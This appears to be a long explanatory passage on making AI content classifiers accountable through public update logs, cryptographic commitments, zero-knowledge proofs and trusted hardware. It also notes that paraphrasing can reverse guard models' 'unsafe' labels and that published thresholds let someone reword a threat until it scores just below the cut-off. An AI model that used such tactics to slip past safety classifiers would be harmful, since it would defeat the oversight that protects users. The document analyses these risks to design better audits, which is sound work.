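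Retirements matter as well as updates. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reports that a police and council programme in south-west England quietly abandoned at least two models that scored people's risk, after Bristol City Council staff lost trust in them. The people those models had scored had good reason to want to know. The UK template has a "Retired" status, but it helps only if the tool already had a record.

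A legal or official requirement to publish doesn't guarantee informative entries. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of them as hard to find or uninformative.

### Whether a log helps people evade detection

The main objection to public logs is that people will use them to avoid being flagged. If a bank announced that it flags cash deposits above $9,000, people trying to avoid scrutiny would soon deposit $8,900 instead. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) addresses this concern by letting departments withhold details that would help people game a tool, and it provides model wording for doing so.

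The best evidence for the objection is indirect. *Guarding the Meaning* found that natural paraphrases can reverse many of a guard model's confident "unsafe" labels, so evading some classifiers takes little effort. But because ordinary rewording was enough, the result doesn't show how much a published log would help someone evade a classifier. To measure that, researchers would have to compare evasion before and after an operator disclosed its criteria. The government's guidance relies instead on a hypothetical example of a fraudster who changes their behaviour to avoid a warning.

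The danger of publishing a detail depends on what else the evader can see. A threshold of 0.70 is nearly useless to someone who never sees a score, but if the operator runs an open-weight model and also publishes its policy prompt, anyone could run a copy and reword a threat until it scored 0.69. An evader can use a criterion such as "paid in cash" without any software.

An operator can reduce the risk by publishing an update's effects but not its settings. The sample entry would keep its test results and flag rates but omit the two thresholds. Outsiders could not then check that the threshold in use is the approved one, or compare it with independent tests, as they can with the Metropolitan Police's 0.64. A gang might still infer from a sudden rise in flags for one small language group that its code word no longer works, so the groups in the published figures need to be fairly large.

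Delaying publication makes a new setting harder to evade, but it also keeps people from objecting when an objection would help most. With a 90-day delay, the lower threshold in the worked example would produce about 1.35 million extra wrong flags before anyone outside the operator could read about the change. The operator could reduce the harm by letting users appeal for some time after publication. A delay doesn't solve the evasion problem if the setting is still in use when the update is published.

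The operator could also give the full entry to a regulator and a summary to the public. UK policy already has departments work out what a full record would contain and remove the sensitive parts before publishing it, ideally marking each gap as exempt with a reason, but the full version stays inside the department. Even if a regulator received it, the public would depend on the regulator to read it, understand it and act, as bank customers do under New York's rule.

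Combining these approaches would probably lose the least. The operator could publish the measured effects immediately, send the regulator the complete entry the same day, and publish the settings once it had replaced them. Users still could not check the current threshold themselves, but they would know that it had changed and how many more people it affected.

### What the operator leaves out

A more basic objection is that a log contains only what the operator chooses to put in it. xAI's missing instruction shows that entries can be wrong without intent to deceive, since the company described the text as a mistake. Automatic publication would prevent many such omissions, and a tamper-evident log would stop an operator from secretly rewriting old entries, but neither would stop the operator from entering a false figure.

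Even a complete and accurate log of edits to a classifier would not record changes in the data it receives. A log of edits to Epic's sepsis model would have been blank while Covid-19 drove up its alerts.

The operator could fill part of this gap by publishing the same measurements on fixed dates, whether or not it had changed anything. These would include the current version's results on the fixed test set, each group's flag rate and share of all messages, and the proportion of flags that reviewers dismissed. Comparing consecutive entries would narrow down the cause of a change in flagging.

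| What differs from the last entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Test results, with no logged change | An unlogged edit, or a supplier's update to the base model |
| One group's flag rate, with the same test results | The group is writing different things |
| A group's share of messages, with the same flag rates | The mix of users has changed |
| The share of dismissed flags, with the same test results | Real threats have become rarer or more common, or familiar phrases have changed meaning |

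For classifiers whose answers vary between runs, the operator should repeat the test several times so that readers don't mistake noise for an edit.

When threats become much rarer, as in the earlier example, the number of flags falls only slightly, but a log entry would show the jump in dismissals. Figures for each group would also show that the overall false-positive rate had risen only because video game fans were sending more of the messages.

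A schedule would also help readers interpret gaps in the log. If xAI had promised an entry every month, even when nothing had changed, the ten-month gap would be a clear lapse.

The interval between log entries has to suit the service. Monthly entries would have been too infrequent for the sepsis alerts, where weekly entries would have shown the rise. Operators can count flags automatically, so frequent entries needn't take much work.

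These entries would still omit threats that the classifier never flags, such as those that use a new code word, unless reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged messages.

An operator could also prepare for a known test date, for example by restoring an approved threshold the day before and lowering it again the day after. Flag rates for the whole period would expose much of this. A regulator could make it harder by testing without warning.

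## Cryptographic commitments to a classifier version

An update log contains whatever the operator enters, so a reader must trust that "settings 8" is the version that started running on 2 March. A versioned commitment makes this easier to check. When a version takes effect, the operator publishes a short fingerprint of it, and an auditor can later compare any copy of the classifier with that fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the threshold or the prompt, so it doesn't help anyone evade detection.

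### How a commitment works

Suppose the operator of the threats classifier commits to settings 7, which use a threshold of 0.80. It takes these steps:

1. Collect everything that determines a flag: the model's weights, the preprocessing code that prepares each message, the threshold and, for a language-model classifier, the policy prompt.
2. Generate a long random number and keep it secret.
3. Run all of this through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 64 characters. Changing one comma in the prompt produces a completely different string.
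4. Publish the string, which is the commitment, in an append-only log.
5. When an auditor asks, hand over the files and the random number. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published string.

As a formula,

commitment = hash(weights, preprocessing, threshold, prompt, random number)

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) requires a commitment to be hiding and binding. Hiding means the commitment string reveals nothing about its contents, and binding means the operator can't later pass off different contents as the original.

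The random number matters most if the operator publishes a separate commitment for each component, which would let outsiders see, for example, that the threshold changed on 2 March and the weights didn't. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so without the random number, anyone could hash all of them and see which one matched the commitment.

In an append-only log, everyone sees the same entries in the same order, and nobody can edit or delete them. This prevents back-dating, which is one of the aims of Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Without the log, an operator challenged over a March flag could write a more defensible policy in June and claim it had been in force all along. Replicate already uses content hashes to identify exact model versions, though a monitoring operator would also have to hash its prompt and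 threshold.

An operator can still cheat in two ways. It can publish ten commitments on the same day and later open whichever one makes it look best, so the log should allow only one live version of each classifier at a time. It can also commit to a threshold of 0.80 and run the classifier at 0.70. An auditor could detect this by rerunning past messages through the committed version, since a flagged message that scores 0.75 would reveal the lower threshold, but the auditor would need the weights and people's private messages to do so.

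### Proving a flag without showing the classifier

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the operator would prove that it knows weights, settings and a random number that match the published commitment, and that the classifier with those weights and settings flags this message. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for commercial models, in which the provider sends a proof with each answer and the user checks it against the public commitment.

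Such a proof must have three properties:

- Completeness: an honest operator can produce a proof that passes the check.
- Soundness: a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies such proofs to audits of language models, explains that the prover therefore can't substitute weights it hasn't committed to.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing more about the weights.

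These proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This avoids multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost always fail the test. A zero-knowledge system adds cryptography that hides the numbers during checks like this.

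Other steps in the network don't reduce to multiplication. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the system handles these by committing in advance to a table of every valid input-output pair. The operator then proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so the operator has to round the model's weights. If the live classifier uses unrounded weights, a message that scores very close to the threshold could get a different answer in the proof. If the model chooses words at random, an operator could rerun it until it gave the desired answer, so the commitment has to fix the source of randomness too.

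### Secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues designed their system for US court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user, because a suspect who learned of the surveillance could change their behaviour.

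In the proposed system, a judge who issues an order publishes a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The police agency publishes a commitment to its data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove only that its request matches some order from a recent group.

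Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force a log to match real events. They rely partly on the participants to watch each other. If an agency logs one request and sends the company another, the company can report it to the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they can log nothing or log consistent false entries.

This weakness is more serious for a monitoring classifier because there may be no second party. The operator runs the classifier, stores the messages and writes the log, while the user may never learn that a message was flagged. The system for courts was also still a proposal in 2018, when MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

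### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general aim of letting people use sensitive information for an agreed purpose without exposing it to other uses. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it.

They identify three problems that usually make this difficult. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes with others, as when a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their name and address. The recursive oversight problem is that an auditor who sees everything becomes one more person who could misuse it. A zero-knowledge proof helps with all three because an auditor can check a flag without receiving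 the weights. If the operator also commits to the message, the auditor can check the flag without receiving the message either.

Trask and colleagues also separate checking a computation from deciding who may change the flow of information, and call the latter "flow governance". A valid proof that the committed classifier flagged a message verifies a computation. It doesn't show that anyone had permission to replace the classifier, which is a matter of flow governance.

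### Verifying a list of known images

Many online services search for child sexual abuse images by comparing users' files with a list of known ones. They use perceptual hashes, which, unlike the hashes in a commitment, stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly edits an image. End-to-end encryption prevents this comparison because the service can't see the files.

Private hash matching can avoid the problem. The service learns which files match its list but nothing about the others, and users don't learn what is on the list. Apple proposed such a system for iCloud Photos in 2021. Bellare's *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* explains that the system would report a user only when the number of matches exceeded a threshold.

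Critics feared that the list would grow to include other kinds of content. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report in *SoK*, a survey of moderation on encrypted services, that civil society groups expected foreign governments to demand such additions. The user's software would run the same way whether the list contained abuse images or political cartoons, and the user couldn't easily tell the difference.

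Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed three ways for the public to check such a system (*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, 2023). The table compares what each check could establish for a list and for a classifier.

| Check | List of known images | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups certify that they approve the contents | They can inspect the image behind each entry | They can test the model, but can't read its criteria from the weights |
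| The operator proves that particular lawful content is not on the list | Settles the question for that content | Shows only that one input isn't flagged; a reworded version might be |
| The service eventually notifies users of false matches | A match is false if the file isn't a copy of a listed image | People may disagree about whether a flag was wrong |

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and compatible with existing matching systems, but accept that technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about the list or the software. For example, outside groups could approve a bad list. They would still be approving specific images, though, and adding an image to the list affects that image and others with similar fingerprints, while retraining a classifier can change the result for any message.

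### How a narrow question becomes a broad one

A system that returns only "flag" or "no flag" seems to reveal little, because each answer is a single bit. When the system checks files against a list of known images, a flag is also fairly easy to interpret, because it means that the file closely resembles an image on the list.

The meaning of a classifier's answer depends on what the model has learned to flag. Suppose an airport retrains its bomb-sniffing dogs to react to large amounts of cash as well. A passenger would see the same dog and the same signal, but the search would now also single out people carrying their savings. Similarly, a threats classifier that learns to flag admiration for past killers would still give one-bit answers, but those answers would now reveal something about people's opinions.

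An operator can also accumulate information about the same people by running each new version on the same stored messages. If each version applies a different criterion and gives one yes-or-no result per person, twenty versions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of results, in principle enough to distinguish a million users. A rule that limits the system to one bit per person would therefore have little effect if the operator could change the criterion every month.

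Scheffler and Mayer suggest that using machine learning instead of matching against a list may reduce confidence in what the system has found, and so may call for a weaker response or more transparency. For instance, an operator might allow automatic action after a match with a known image but require a person to review anything that a classifier flags. A commitment would show whether the classifier had changed between two dates, but someone would still have to test it to find out what it flags.

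### Early prototypes

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that a model reaches a stated accuracy or fairness figure on public data while keeping its weights secret. With such a proof, an operator couldn't enter a false figure for the fixed test set in its update log, but it could still tune the classifier to the public data.

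*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZKAudit, a system in which the developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights, then proves that honest training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data and the model, and the developer proves that the answer is correct. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights.

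ZKAudit doesn't protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data, and the same gap would matter for scope drift. If annotators start labelling admiration for killers as a threat, the operator can train honestly on those labels and produce a valid proof. To find the problem, an auditor would have to request a calculation that exposes it, such as the share of positive labels on messages that contain no threat under the original instructions.

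### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs now work for language models of a useful size, but they remain slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects reported costs, including these:

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One answer, about 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 |
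| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | Some of the operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds on one A100 |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | One step of fine-tuning | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |

Proving time varies with the set-up. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT's proving time at 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 processor cores. That is more than three times as long per token as the figure in the table. The same machine generated the model's answer in less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

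Checking a proof is much faster than making one, so most of the work falls on the operator who produces the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.36 seconds to check it. The proof was 183 kilobytes.

Suppose the messaging service in the worked example uses a 13-billion-parameter classifier, and each message with its prompt is 600 tokens long. At zkLLM's rate of 0.39 seconds per token, proving one decision would take nearly four minutes. Proving all 1,000,000 decisions a day would require about 2,700 A100s running continuously. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost about $130,000 a day.

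But auditors don't need a proof of every decision. Suppose the operator commits to a prompt about threats and then secretly adds "or glorify" to it. The classifier now flags 7,895 messages a day, including 2,000 that the committed version wouldn't have flagged. The operator first has to commit to the full list of flags, and the auditor then picks 20 at random. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 is among the 2,000, and the operator can't produce a valid proof for any of those. All 20 proofs would take less than an hour and a half on one A100.

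A secret reduction in flagging is harder to catch. If the operator stopped flagging half the messages that the committed version flags, the missing flags would be scattered among nearly a million unflagged messages. The auditor would need proofs for about 1,000 random unflagged messages to have a 95% chance of finding a missing flag, and generating those proofs would take nearly three days on the same chip. A large company could still afford that. Both calculations assume that the operator's lists are complete, which the proofs can't guarantee.

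Proofs for larger classifiers would take more computation. So would proofs for a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, because a full proof would have to cover every token it generates. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates tools for governing AI systems in use, rates this kind of proof "Requires R&D". None of the four vendors it examined sells such proofs, and it puts the overhead for frontier models orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. That judgement is about providing a proof with every output, so it doesn't rule out occasional audits of a smaller classifier.

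Some newer designs save work by proving only part of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language-model services, fixes the weights when the provider publishes its commitment, then proves a sample of the multiplications in each response. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, it doesn't need to read the unused ones.

The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens one path through the network for checking. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, takes about 12 milliseconds to check, and reveals the weights on that path. Each check gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it covers less of the computation.

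Proving how a classifier was trained is even harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the length, randomness and complexity of training. VeriLoRA avoids much of the work by covering only fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. At 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would still take almost three days. An operator that retrains monthly could manage that, and then show that a new version came from the old one and a committed set of labels.

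### Trusted hardware

An operator can avoid most of this overhead by running the classifier in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. The chip signs a statement that includes a hash of the software it has loaded. An auditor can compare that hash with the commitment.

A classifier running inside a protected area of a chip works at close to its normal speed, so every decision can come with a signed statement that includes a hash of the software. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area. The hash covers only what the designers chose to include. If the software reads its threshold from a settings file that the hash doesn't cover, the operator can change the threshold without changing the hash.

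*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits where the auditor wants evidence that relies only on cryptography. It recommends sampling for heavy, continuous traffic and trusted hardware where people are willing to trust the chip. A messaging service could combine these by classifying every message on trusted hardware and generating zero-knowledge proofs for a few randomly chosen flags each week.

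For many operators, the simplest method may be enough: an independent auditor with legal access to the classifier opens the commitment and reruns a sample of messages. This requires no special proofs or chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when nobody outside the operator is allowed to see the weights or the messages. They also limit oversight, because an auditor who can't read a message can't judge whether the flag was right.

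### Commitments and the four routes of change

When an operator retrains a classifier, the weights change and the old commitment no longer matches. An operator who hides the change by not publishing a new commitment risks failing the next audit. But the new commitment doesn't show how large the change was, because it looks just as different after a tiny correction as after an update that replaces 86% of the flagged set. The operator still has to measure the churn in the flagged set and publish it.

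Threshold and prompt edits also break the commitment if it covers them. Publishing a hash of the weights alone would let an operator lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 and still pass every check. An alert cap like U.S. Bank's is harder to commit to because the cut-off moves with the traffic, so the operator would have to commit to the rule that sets the cut-off instead of to one number. The operator could also commit to its written escalation criterion, but no proof can show that human reviewers follow it.

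Input shift does not change the commitment. Epic's sepsis model, for example, would have matched the same hash before and after Covid-19 arrived. A growing face-search gallery is different because the operator adds the photographs. If the commitment includes a hash of the gallery, each addition will change that hash. The police might add photographs every day, so they would also need to publish the gallery's size to make these changes informative.

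An operator that rents a hosted base model may be unable to commit to its weights. The operator can hash its own prompt, its threshold and the model's name, but the supplier can change the weights behind that name. The supplier would have to publish its own commitment and prove that each answer came from the committed model, or run the model on trusted hardware. An operator that downloads an open-weight model can hash the files itself, and anyone can check that hash against the published model.

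### Unchanged criteria can still be wrong

A commitment can prove that a classifier has not changed, but the classifier may have been unacceptable from the start. If the first version wrongly flagged journalists who report on threats, every later proof would confirm that the operator was still using that version. Trask and colleagues call such tools "morally agnostic" and warn that people could use them to enforce harmful flows of information as precisely as good ones.

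Proofs could make a bad system look respectable. An operator might advertise "cryptographically verified" monitoring when it has verified only that a secret rule matches a secret commitment. A user who received such a proof would know that the operator had applied its usual classifier, but not why the classifier flagged the message or whether anyone had approved its criteria.

Commitments are useful because they make other safeguards harder to bypass. An approval board can record the commitment for the version it tested and approved, and an auditor can later check that the operator is still running that version. A commitment would also help a person who challenges an old flag in court. The judge could check that the version the operator hands over matches the commitment published at the time, instead of having to accept whichever version the operator finds easiest to defend.
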